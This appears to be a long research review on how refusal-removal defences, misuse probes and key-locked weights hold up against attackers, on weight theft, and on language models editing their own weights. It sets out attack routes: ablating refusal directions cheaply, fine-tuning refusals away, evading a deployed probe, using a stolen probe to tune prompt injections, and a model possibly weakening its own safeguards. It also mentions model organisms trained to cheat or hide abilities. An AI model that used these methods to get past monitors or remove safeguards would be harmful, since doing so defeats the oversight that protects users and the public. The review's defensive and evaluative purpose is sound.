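Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO), leave the refusal direction in place and try to mislead anyone who looks for it. DDO modifies a few neurons that contribute little to the model so that, on harmful prompts, they add a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts then finds mostly this decoy signal.

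Suppose the averages differ by 5 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 50 at right angles to it. The combined difference has a length of √(5² + 50²), or about 50.2. Its overlap with the refusal direction is 5/50.2, or about 0.1, compared with 1 for a perfect estimate. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general upper limit on this overlap that falls as the decoys get stronger.

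On Llama 3 8B, the standard attack got harmful answers to 85% of requests without the defence and 1.8% with it. The rate with the defence stayed below 10% in all six model families tested. The defence also cut the success rate of a popular automated tool for removing refusals from 88.7% to 18%. Each optimization run takes about two minutes on one chip and changes none of the model's other weights, so a developer could repeat it for every new release.

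The defence did much worse against attackers who repeated their estimate after each edit, since they could remove the decoy and estimate again. In the worst case, these attackers succeeded on 65% of requests, compared with 58% against the best defence that requires retraining. Muhamed and colleagues assumed, as Kerckhoffs recommended, that the attacker knows about the decoys. Such an attacker will repeat the estimate, so the 65% is more informative than the 1.8%.

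They also assumed that the attacker has never had the original model, which is reasonable for a developer who adds decoys before the first release. They suggested that hosting platforms and distributors could harden models too, but if the original is already public, an attacker can download that instead. Brugere and colleagues left DDO out of their comparison because it came out after they ran their tests.

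### When the attack is repeated

Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) tested a defence much like INSEP against repeated attack in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* They trained Llama 3.2 1B to have similar average activations for harmful and harmless prompts while imitating the original model's outputs, so that it would still answer harmless requests. The attack removed up to 20 directions, one at a time, and the researchers recorded when they could be confident that the model refused fewer than 30% of harmful prompts.

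The result depended on where the attack looked for directions:

| Model and search | Directions removed: original | Directions removed: trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, first 80% of layers | 4 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, all layers | Not within 20 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, first 80% of layers | 2 | 1 |

In the first row, the attack skipped the last fifth of the layers, following a convention from earlier research on refusal, and the defence appeared to succeed. When the attack could search every layer, the defence failed after three directions, two of which came from the last fifth. Training had apparently moved part of the refusal signal to layers that the standard attack did not search.

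The wider search could fail on the original model because the attack picks the direction that looks best at each step, and a promising early choice can lead to a worse sequence. An attacker can try both searches and use the better one, which took four directions on the original model and three on the trained model, so the defence didn't help. Merchan and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each version, so a difference of one direction means little.

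INSEP's evaluation avoids this mistake, because its attacks could choose among all the layers. The study still gives reason to doubt any defence tested only against the attack its designers had in mind. It also shows how easily such training damages a model. Training Llama to match both the averages and the spread of the activations, without also training it to imitate the original model, raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 7.8% to 52.8%.

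### Making the model state the user's intent

In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) observe that many models refuse in a shallow way. These models have learned to begin with a stock apology, and an attacker who prevents it often gets an answer. Yeo and colleagues therefore train models to write down what the user is trying to achieve before they respond. If refusal depends on that statement, a single refusal direction should matter less, although other directions may still influence what the model writes about intent.

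The defence used only 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of one strong jailbreak method from 88% to 19% and of another from 90% to 7%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the second method still worked 49% of the time, down from 99%. These are good results against people who can only send prompts.

Yeo and colleagues' results are less convincing against people who hold the weights. Their method adds a marker to the end of each request that tells the model to state the request's intent before answering, and a downloader can run the model without it. They also tested fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, which succeeded 71% of the time on the ordinary Llama model and never on theirs. However, they mixed ten safety examples that included statements of intent into the training data. A company that sells fine-tuning can require these examples because it runs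 the training, but someone training a downloaded copy would leave them out.

### What fine-tuning does to these defences

None of these studies shows that a defence withstands a downloader who simply trains the refusals away.

| Defence | Tested against | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Weight edits and supplied openings | Fine-tuning, apart from one small test; directions optimized against the defended model |
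| DDO | Single, repeated and automated removal of directions | Fine-tuning; attackers with the original weights |
| Representation matching | Removal of up to 20 directions | Fine-tuning and most other changes to the weights |
| Intent-aware training | Jailbreaks, supplied openings and fine-tuning with safety examples | Fine-tuning on data the attacker fully controls |

Brugere and colleagues' small test of seven defences on Llama 3.2 1B had discouraging results. One defence, INSEP, reduced the harm score under the worst weight edit from 0.832 to 0.146. But after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. Scores for the other six ranged from 0.705 to 0.790, and four did worse than no defence.

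Fine-tuning defeated every defence, so it hardly distinguishes one from another, and the researchers reasonably left it out of their main ranking. But for a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model, those failures matter more than the ranking.

These defences could still have some value. If the easy tools for removing a direction stopped working, hobbyists would make fewer altered copies, and copies of unpopular models might not appear at all. The defences would do little to protect a popular model, since once one person shares an altered copy, others can use it.

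### A fixed target

A developer must choose a defence before release and cannot improve the copies people have already downloaded. An attacker can study the finished model for months on private computers, where no one else notices the failed attempts. In Brugere and colleagues' threat model, the defender acts once and never sees the attacker's prompts, while the attacker has unlimited computing power.

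An attacker who downloads the weights can also choose which attack to use, and needs only one that works. On Qwen 2.5 7B, LAT held the harm score to 0.002 when the attacker supplied the opening of the answer, but an automated weight-editing tool raised it to 0.862. New attacks keep appearing, and attackers will be able to try them on models that have already been published.

An average over known attacks is a poor guide to how long a released defence will last. Brugere and colleagues say that INSEP makes attacks that estimate a direction harder to carry out, but they expect future attacks to use nonlinear methods that it was not built to resist.

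### Reflection's probe for Beam

A company that runs an open model can monitor how people use it instead of hardening the weights. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI, an American developer, built the Iris Cyber Probe to do this for Beam, the company's model with 501 billion weights. They designed it to catch both requests for help with cyberattacks and harmful actions by Beam itself.

The probe, which has about 350,000 weights, reads the activations entering one of Beam's middle layers and scores every token. It carries a small running memory from each token to the next, so it can follow a long task in which Beam uses tools and the danger emerges gradually. Google's probes for Gemini instead score a whole prompt. In a test with 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced Beam's throughput by 0.6% when it ran on its own chip and by 4.8% when it shared Beam's.

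Reflection divided about 52,000 training conversations into more than a million chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled each chunk by answering a series of questions about Reflection's cyber policy. Labelling chunks instead of whole conversations trained the probe to detect where the harm occurred. If Beam refuses a harmful request, the probe's score should rise during the request and fall during the refusal.

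Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set would trigger an alert. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. With a 1% limit, the probe detected 65.0% and Kimi K3 27.7%. With the 5% limit, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

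The same labelling process produced the training and test labels, so the 93.1% partly measures how well the probe learned one judge's opinions. The language models also did better than the probe on single requests when few false alarms were allowed. The probe's advantage is in long tasks, the kind it trained on.

### Why a replay is weaker evidence

Reflection tested the probe on records of real attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade had attacked Beam repeatedly, revising its methods as it went, and 8.27% of its attempts had succeeded. Alfano and colleagues ran the successful conversations through Beam again with the probe attached. They estimated that the success rate would have fallen to 0.56% if every attack the probe flagged by the end of the answer had been blocked.

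Shade adapted its attacks to Beam running without the probe, so it never had to find wording that the probe would miss. An attacker facing the probe would see some attempts fail and try others, and might well find attacks that Shade had no reason to try. The replay shows that the probe recognizes attacks developed without it in place, which is useful because many attackers will reuse known methods.

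The 0.56% average also obscures differences between goals. Shade pursued 88 harmful goals and achieved 77 of them at least once. With the probe, 16 of the 88 still had at least one success that nothing flagged. Someone who wants one of those 16 outcomes and can keep trying is much less constrained than the average suggests.

A live test could also turn out better for Reflection than the replay. A real service could suspend an account after several alerts, and a recording cannot show how many attacks that would cut short. Attackers who adapt might not defeat the probe either, since feedback did not help the attacking model in Google's experiment. Settling the question requires a live test with attackers who know about the probe and can respond to it.

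### Which copies the probe can protect

Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection released Beam's weights on October 16, 2026. According to FutureSearch, they are on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and redistribute the model.

It is less clear whether the probe's own weights are public. Reflection offers instructions for connecting the probe to vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that many companies use to run open models. Alfano et al. also thank a colleague for helping bring it into the open-source ecosystem. Both suggest that Reflection wants other hosts to use the probe, but neither establishes that anyone can download the trained version.

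Even a public probe protects only the copies whose operators choose to run it:

| Where Beam runs | Who controls the probe | What it can protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection's own service | Reflection | Customers who misuse Beam |
| Another company's service | That company | The same, if the company installs the probe |
| A business's own servers | The business | Misuse by staff, or by outsiders who reach its AI agents |
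| An attacker's own or rented servers | The attacker | Nothing, because the attacker can leave it out |

A probe run by hosts may cover much of Beam's use. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, so it will not fit on an ordinary laptop, and most people will use it through a host. But a criminal group with some money can rent the hardware and run Beam without the probe.

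The public weights also make the hosted copies harder to guard. An attacker can practise on the same model the host runs and get nearly the same activations from the same text, which someone attacking Claude cannot do. If the trained probe is public too, the attacker can see its exact scores. If it is private, the attacker can train a substitute from the published design, but without Reflection's million labelled chunks, the substitute will probably predict the real probe's scores less accurately.

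Reflection therefore faces a trade-off in publishing the probe, as it does with the model. Publishing it would let every honest host monitor Beam, but keeping it private would make the monitoring on Reflection's own service harder to evade. Hosts could get some of both benefits by retraining a public probe on private examples, so that attackers could not practise on the exact version in use. Anyone who fine-tunes Beam should also retrain the probe, because Reflection trained it on the original model's activations, which fine-tuning changes.

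## What a thief of frontier weights gains from interpretability research

In this section, the attacker is someone who steals the weights of a leading closed model, and the defender is the model's developer. Much of the protection around a closed model runs on the developer's servers, so a stolen copy would lack it. A thief who plans to rely on the stolen model also has to guard against hidden faults in it, and in that respect is a defender too.

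### Leaks so far

In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared on Hugging Face. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was a Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early customer. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites press reports of both leaks and regards at least one as the permanent loss of a leading model.

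Both models seem to have leaked from people outside the company who already had a copy, so neither leak shows how well a developer's own servers resist a break-in. Interpretability also made no difference to LLaMA, because it was a base model with no trained refusals to remove.

No theft of a closed frontier model's weights is publicly known as of early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

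Some incidents in 2026 resembled weight theft but gave the intruders much less. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). A company that trains its own model on Claude's answers gets different weights and activations, so a probe or steering direction made for Claude would not work on it. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The group could use the model, but a developer can shut such users out as long as the weights stay on its servers.

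### Who could steal the weights

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights or help steal them, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, with every copy tracked |
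| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except in production |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, though Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure. If that is right, a criminal gang would probably fail to steal the weights, but a determined state might succeed.

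In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. By August 2026 it had concluded, in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), that developers could build an SL5 site with proven technology, at least if the site only runs finished models. Such a site would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Interpretability researchers would find it hard to work there, because they constantly write new code and need to read large amounts of internal data.

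Interpretability research also makes ordinary sites harder to secure. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. A company can reduce how many people need access by having its interpretability staff send experiments to an internal service, much as researchers send them to NDIF. The staff could then study activations without being able to copy the model.

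### What works without the developer

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

| What protects or explains the model | What the thief has |
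|---|---|
| Probes and filters on the developer's servers | Nothing to get past, because they don't run on the stolen copy |
| Logs, rate limits and account bans | Nothing to get past |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Still there until the thief removes them |
| Published interpretability methods | Free, and now usable on this model |
| Tools fitted to this model | Must rebuild them or steal them separately |
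| What the developer's staff know | Must rediscover it, or get it from people or documents |
| Later repairs and improvements | None, unless the thief steals again |

Testers found only one serious way past Anthropic's hidden probe and its companion classifier. A thief would not need to get past either safeguard, because neither would be running on the stolen copy of the model.

Some thieves would not have to remove refusals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that AI companies commonly keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safeguards, for research and safety tests. Stealing one of these would save a thief more work than stealing all of the company's interpretability tools.

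### Refusals, with and without interpretability

A thief who takes the ordinary model can use published research to remove its refusal direction quickly. The rough calculations below estimate how much this saves over plain fine-tuning. They assume that the stolen model has a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, and that renting an Nvidia H100 chip costs $3 an hour.

Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusals from a model with 70 billion weights costs less than $5. If the cost grows in proportion to the model's size, doing the same to a model with a trillion weights would cost at most about $70.

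Suppose the thief fine-tunes the model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 6 × 10¹⁹ in total. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 42 hours, which would cost about $125. The published method therefore saves around $55 in computing per attempt. Even if fine-tuning took 50 attempts to get right, it would cost only about $6,000.

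Memory makes a bigger difference. The weights alone take up 2 terabytes, enough to fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Ordinary fine-tuning also has to store gradients and other running values. At a typical 16 bytes per weight, it would need about 200 of these chips at once. A thief could avoid most of the extra memory use by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

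These savings would matter little to a thief who could steal the weights and afford the hardware to run them. They could matter more if the thief then posted the weights online, as happened with LLaMA, because people with far less money could try to alter them. But once one person shared an altered copy, the others would not need to make their own.

### Tools fitted to the stolen model

A developer's own probes, directions and autoencoders work on the stolen model immediately, since they were made for its activations. The next table estimates what it would cost a thief to make them instead, for the same trillion-weight model with activations of 8,192 numbers:

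| Tool | Approximate size | Cost of making a new one | Main use to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 16 kilobytes | $70 | Removing refusals |
| Probe for misuse | Up to about a megabyte | Little computing, but thousands of labelled examples | Finding text the developer's monitor misses |
| Sparse autoencoder with a million features | 33 gigabytes | $14,000 | Exploring what the model represents |
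| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | Over 2 terabytes | $64,000 or more | Looking for hidden motives |

The sparse autoencoder figure is based on the thief running a billion tokens through the model, for about $4,000, and then paying to have a language model label the features. The labeling costs another $10,000, at 2,000 tokens per feature and half a cent per thousand tokens.

The NLA figure scales up the 576 chip-hours of reinforcement learning that Anthropic's researchers used for Gemma 3 27B. It leaves out the earlier training stage, and the true figure could be much higher, because the researchers warned that the method may be impractical for the largest models. An NLA is the tool most worth stealing, but it would help a thief more with understanding the model than with removing refusals.

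A stolen probe could help a thief attack people who still use the original model, even though the thief's own copy is beyond the developer's monitoring. Many businesses let Claude or a similar model read emails and web pages, and an attacker can plant instructions in those texts to hijack the model. A thief with the weights could use gradients to search for wording that works, then use the probe to check whether the developer's monitor would miss it. The thief could train a substitute probe, but the stolen one gives the same scores as the developer's, including where those scores are wrong.

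The developer can retrain the probe, but the new one will probably resemble the old one. A lasting fix may therefore require moving customers to a new model, which would make the stolen tools much less useful.

### What employees know

Published papers leave out much of what a research team learns, such as which layers give good readings, which feature labels are misleading and which experiments failed. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the security levels to this sort of knowledge in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They focused on techniques that make AI systems better or more efficient and did not examine interpretability in particular, but much of their analysis applies to it.

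They contrast a stolen model, which a thief can use at once, with a stolen technique, which helps only people with the resources to apply it but remains useful for later models. By the same logic, a stolen probe loses its value when the developer replaces the model, but knowing how to build a good one remains useful. A thief who wanted only to remove refusals would gain almost nothing from this knowledge, because the published methods are already good enough. A thief who wanted to audit the model might save weeks or months, though this is a guess.

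Knowledge is also harder to guard than weights. A trillion-weight model fills terabytes of storage, but an employee can explain a useful trick in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing information so that few people know all of it.

A current criminal case shows why companies worry about secrets leaking through conversations. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that the room was used for meetings on confidential technical matters. The engineer is presumed innocent, and prosecutors have not alleged a motive or said what the device captured. OpenAI says nobody took any weights, source code or customer data.

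A disloyal interpretability researcher could be the most damaging thief, because they might have access to both the weights and the tools fitted to them, and know how to use those tools.

### A thief who needs to trust the model

A criminal who wants help writing malicious software can try the stolen model's answers and discard the bad ones. A government that wants to run the model inside its own military or intelligence systems needs more confidence in the model, because it would not know everything the developer had trained into it.

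A thief might also steal the wrong model. AI companies keep what *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes as "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave badly, for instance by cheating or by hiding their abilities in tests. A thief could copy one of these by mistake and end up relying on it. The developer might also have planted it as a honeypot, a decoy that helps expose intruders. RAND lists honeypots among its SL3 measures.

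A thief of frontier weights would have good reason to use interpretability defensively, to check the stolen model for hidden motives. Anthropic's auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5 is a fairly close comparison. Auditors who had NLAs but no training data found the planted motive 12–15% of the time. A thief would probably lack the training data too, but could use the weights to build an NLA, as Anthropic did.

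If the stolen model might be a decoy, the probe stored with it might be one too, so the thief would be wise to build new tools instead of trusting stolen ones. This further reduces the value of stealing the developer's tools.

But 12–15% is far from assurance. Although current tools can sometimes find a hidden fault, they cannot show that a model has none. This is a serious limitation for honest auditors, but it gives developers a modest advantage over thieves, because a thief who wants to rely on the model has to worry about every fault it might contain. An attacker who wants to remove refusals needs only one edit that works. Some governments might decide that a stolen model is too risky to connect to anything important.

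Better auditing tools would weaken that deterrent. They could also prevent an accident by helping a government discover that its stolen model was dangerous before putting it in charge of something. Which effect matters more depends on what the government would do with a model it trusted.

### What to publish and what to lock away

Secrecy about general methods would do little to stop the thieves most likely to succeed. A state that can defeat SL3 security is probably outside Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", because it can also hire researchers to find a refusal direction or train an autoencoder. Publishing a method doesn't help it steal the weights and saves it relatively little work afterwards.

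Publishing interpretability methods is useful whether or not anyone steals frontier weights. Outsiders can check the methods, as Dingeto did with Anthropic's NLA for Qwen, and companies that host open models can use them to build monitors. These benefits make a good case for publishing general methods even if a thief might one day use them.

The case for publishing tools fitted to a closed model is much weaker. Other researchers would gain little from seeing Claude's refusal direction because they can't use it without Claude's activations, but someone who had stolen the weights could use it immediately.

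Developers can also store fitted tools separately from the weights, under different credentials, so that one break-in doesn't yield both. Storing a refusal direction separately would do little to protect the developer's other defences, because a thief can make a new direction for about $70. Separate storage would do more to protect an expensive autoencoder or a large set of labelled examples. Examples for a weapons probe need special care, since they may include answers that would be dangerous even without the model.

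Separate storage has practical limits. A live probe has to read activations as the model produces them, so an intruder on the server that runs the model may be able to copy the probe too. Anyone who steals the NLA's verbalizer has stolen a working version of the model. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get around good security. An NLA on a research server could easily become such a copy, so it needs the same protection as the model.

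### Weights that need a key

A developer could also try to make the weights useless without a secret stored elsewhere. In *SpanKey*, Yan (2026) trained networks to work properly only when the software running them uses a secret key to change their activations. The technique resembles steering, except that the network is trained to depend on the change.

The developer keeps a secret matrix, B, with a few rows. For each use, the software makes a key by multiplying each row by a random coefficient and adding the results. Suppose that activations have three numbers and B has one row, (1, 0, 2). Then (0.5, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −2) are valid keys because they are multiples of that row, but (1, 1, 0) is not. In the simplest version, the software adds a small multiple of the key to the activation. Adding a tenth of the first key to (2, 3, 6) gives (2.05, 3, 6.1). Most experiments used a version that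 scales each number in the activation up or down according to the key.

At first some of the networks learned to ignore the key. An image classifier trained only with valid keys got 90.4% of test images right with a valid key and 90.1% with a wrong one. Yan fixed this by adding an extra answer, "reject", and training the network to give that answer when the key was wrong. Accuracy was then 90.3% with a valid key and zero with a wrong key or none.

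The method also worked on small language models. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, the largest model tested, classified the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5% accuracy when it had a valid key and always failed without one. GPT-2's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 14.8 with a valid key and about 42,000 without one. Since its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, its predictions without a key were almost random.

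Yan then tested what a thief could do with the weights but not the key, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits:

| What the thief does | Digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Runs the network without a key | 0.9% |
| Replaces the final layer and trains on 50 labelled digits | 97.9% |
| Keeps only the earliest layer and trains a new final layer on 50 digits | 58.8% |
| Trains a new network from nothing on 50 digits | 64.8% |
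| Has the secret matrix and uses a valid key | 99.0% |

Fifty examples were enough to remove almost all the protection. The network could still recognise digits, so the thief only had to repair the last step. A large language model might be just as easy to repair, or it might be harder because its output is much more complicated than a choice among ten digits. The attacks covered only the digit network, and a trillion-weight model would be 2,000 times the size of the largest model in the study. A thief who planned to fine-tune away the model's refusals could try to remove the protection in the same training run.

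The key must also be available wherever the model runs. Yan found that anyone who knows B can use any coefficients, so an intruder who copies both B and the weights from a live server has everything needed. Experts interviewed by RAND strongly favoured confidential computing, in which hardware protects the weights even while the model is running, though in 2024 it was not ready for production at this scale. SpanKey could add some protection for a copy stored apart from its key, but ordinary encryption already protects such a copy, and a thief can't undo it by training on 50 examples.

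## A language model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5 27B access to its own weights. They asked it to get better at competition mathematics by rewriting them, without any training.

In this case the model uses the tools on itself. It acts as a defender when it repairs its own fault. It would be an attacker if it used the same access to weaken its own safeguards, but the study did not test this.

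### A session from diagnosis to decision

Each session on the model's own weights begins with a diagnostic test of 256 practice problems. The researchers' software reports how many answers were right and how many ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. In the session that produced the first submitted edit, the limit was 4,096 tokens per answer. The model got 18.8% right and ran out of tokens on 80.5%, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it took too long to stop.

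On each turn, the model either runs Python code that reads or replaces weights, requests its activations on texts it picks, or has the original and edited versions answer practice problems. It may run code up to 200 times but make only 20 requests for activations or answers, each covering up to a few hundred texts. The software blocks gradients and training, so the model has to write every change as code. Its edits affect only the copy under test, and it keeps reasoning with its original weights.

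In this session, the model first edited late layers, where its activations on finished and unfinished answers differed most. Most tests showed these edits made it worse. It then tried the early layer 8, where it computed a direction as the difference between its average activations on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. It removed 5% of that direction from what the layer writes, and submitted the edit after three tests supported it.

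### The edit in two dimensions

The researchers had supplied a function that does this by computing W − αuuᵀW. W is a weight matrix that produces part of a layer's output, u is a direction of length one, and α is the share of u to remove. The function finds how much of u each column of W contains and subtracts α times that amount.

Suppose W has two columns, (5, 5) and (4, −3), and u is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the first column with u is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. With α at 0.05, the edit subtracts 0.05 × 7 × u = (0.21, 0.28), which leaves (4.79, 4.72). The dot product of the second column with u is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so the edit doesn't change that column for any value of α.

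| α | First column afterwards | Amount of u in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (5, 5) | 7 |
| 0.05 | (4.79, 4.72) | 6.65 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| 5 | (−16, −23) | −28 |

The same projection removes refusals from a downloaded model when α is 1 and u is the refusal direction. In a later session, the Qwen model set α to 5, which reverses the direction and makes it four times as strong.

### A small paired test

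The model needs to know whether an edit helped or whether it was lucky with the problems. In a paired test, the original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds, so a hard problem is equally hard for both. Here is a small example with four problems and two answers to each:

| Problem | Right without the edit | Right with the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | +1 |
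| B | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | +0.5 |
| C | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | −0.5 |

The average change is +0.25, a gain of 25 percentage points. To find the standard error, we square each problem's distance from that average and add the squares: 0.5625 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 1.25. We then divide by m(m − 1), which is 12 for these four problems, and take the square root, which gives 0.32, or 32 points. The gain is smaller than its standard error, so the test gives little reason to keep the edit. With 64 problems in the same proportions, the standard error would be 7 points, and a 25-point gain would be convincing.

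In the model's last three tests of its layer 8 edit, which covered 39 practice problems in total, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. Results improved on 12 problems and got worse on two. On 490 problems that the model had not seen in any session, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%. The practice tests probably overstated the edit's benefit, because the model had used those problems to find the edit and because the tests' tighter token limit made unfinished answers much more common.

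### Eight sessions with an outside check

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. They reserved some practice problems that the model could not read, and their software tested each finished edit on 256 of them before the model decided whether to submit it. They ran eight sessions this way and report all of them:

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems | Decision | Change on 490 unseen problems |
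|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in seven layers | +2.5 points | Submitted | +0.5 points |
| 2 | One direction reversed in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 5 | Decay rate changed in one layer | +0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 6 | Decay rate changed in nine layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |
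| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | Not tested | Withdrawn | Not tested |

The best edit, from session 8, raised accuracy on the unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It changed the time-step bias rather than removing a direction. Most of the model's layers use linear attention, which keeps a running memory of the text, and the time-step bias affects how quickly that memory fades. The explanation the model generated was that faster fading kept long reasoning from getting stuck.

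The edit probably helped the model finish its answers more than it improved its mathematics. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, which is enough to account for the whole gain in accuracy. It's unclear how much of the gain would remain if the model had more tokens.

The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions, three times because everything it tried had failed its own tests and twice after the outside check. The check was good for exposing edits that did nothing but poor for ranking the useful ones. Sessions 1 and 8 both scored +2.5 on the check but differed by six points on the unseen problems.

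Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over the eight sessions. But every session restarted from the original weights, so later sessions did not build on earlier ones. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, and three edits of unequal quality would appear in order from worst to best by chance one time in six. The study shows that the model can sometimes improve itself once, but not whether it could keep doing so.

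### Repairing a damaged copy

A model may fail to improve itself because it is a poor editor or because its weights contain nothing that a small edit could fix. To separate these explanations, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model. They replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers spread 200 times as widely as the matrix's normal weights. They then had the undamaged model repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt.

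The model first wrongly suspected the earliest layers, then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 in the others it examined. The model capped the weights in that matrix and 19 others at 15 times the median.

| Version of the model | Share of 200 unseen problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0% |
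| After the model's repair | 33.0% |
| After capping only the damaged matrix | 55.0% |
| After capping only the other 19 | 0.5% |

The model had found the right matrix, but its unnecessary changes to the other 19 lowered the score by 22 points. The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on mathematics in text. Across six image benchmarks, accuracy was 7.3% for the damaged copy, 70.2% for the repaired one and 84.3% for the original.

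The model could have cheated by copying the original weights, since its Python session did not block access to other files. Fan and colleagues read the code it ran and found that it had never opened the original weights. The repaired values also do not resemble the original ones.

This result is useful to anyone whose model file gets corrupted, but an auditor looking for hidden faults can learn little from it. The damage was extreme. In earlier trials, random numbers spread 20 or 60 times as widely as normal had barely affected the model's accuracy. A planted backdoor or hidden motive need not involve any abnormally large weight, so a search for outliers could easily miss it.

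The editor also didn't need to be the model it was editing, because it learned about its weights and activations through tools that would have given anyone else the same readings. Fan and colleagues did not test whether another model of similar ability would have done as well. The results therefore don't particularly support the idea that models have privileged access to their own internal states.

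### Smaller models

The researchers gave the same two tasks to models from the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. None of them improved itself or repaired its damaged copy.

The smallest model rarely wrote code that ran, and described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-parameter model kept adding random changes even though its edited version solved nothing in any of 17 paired tests, and it withdrew them all only at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not show whether the edits made it worse. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero.

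Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair task supports this fairly well, because all four model sizes had the same conditions, though each had only one attempt. The evidence on self-improvement is weaker. The 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit as the smaller models. It succeeded only with a shorter limit, which made tests faster and let it run more of them. The smaller models were never given that shorter limit.

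### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a smaller model

Earlier in November 2026, a stronger model had edited a weaker one. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradients. The Qwen model, which has 0.8 billion weights, often repeats the same lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra found a direction associated with the repetition and changed 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total) in two layers to counteract it.

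Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results from the researchers' documentation:

| Measure | Original model | After Astra's edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
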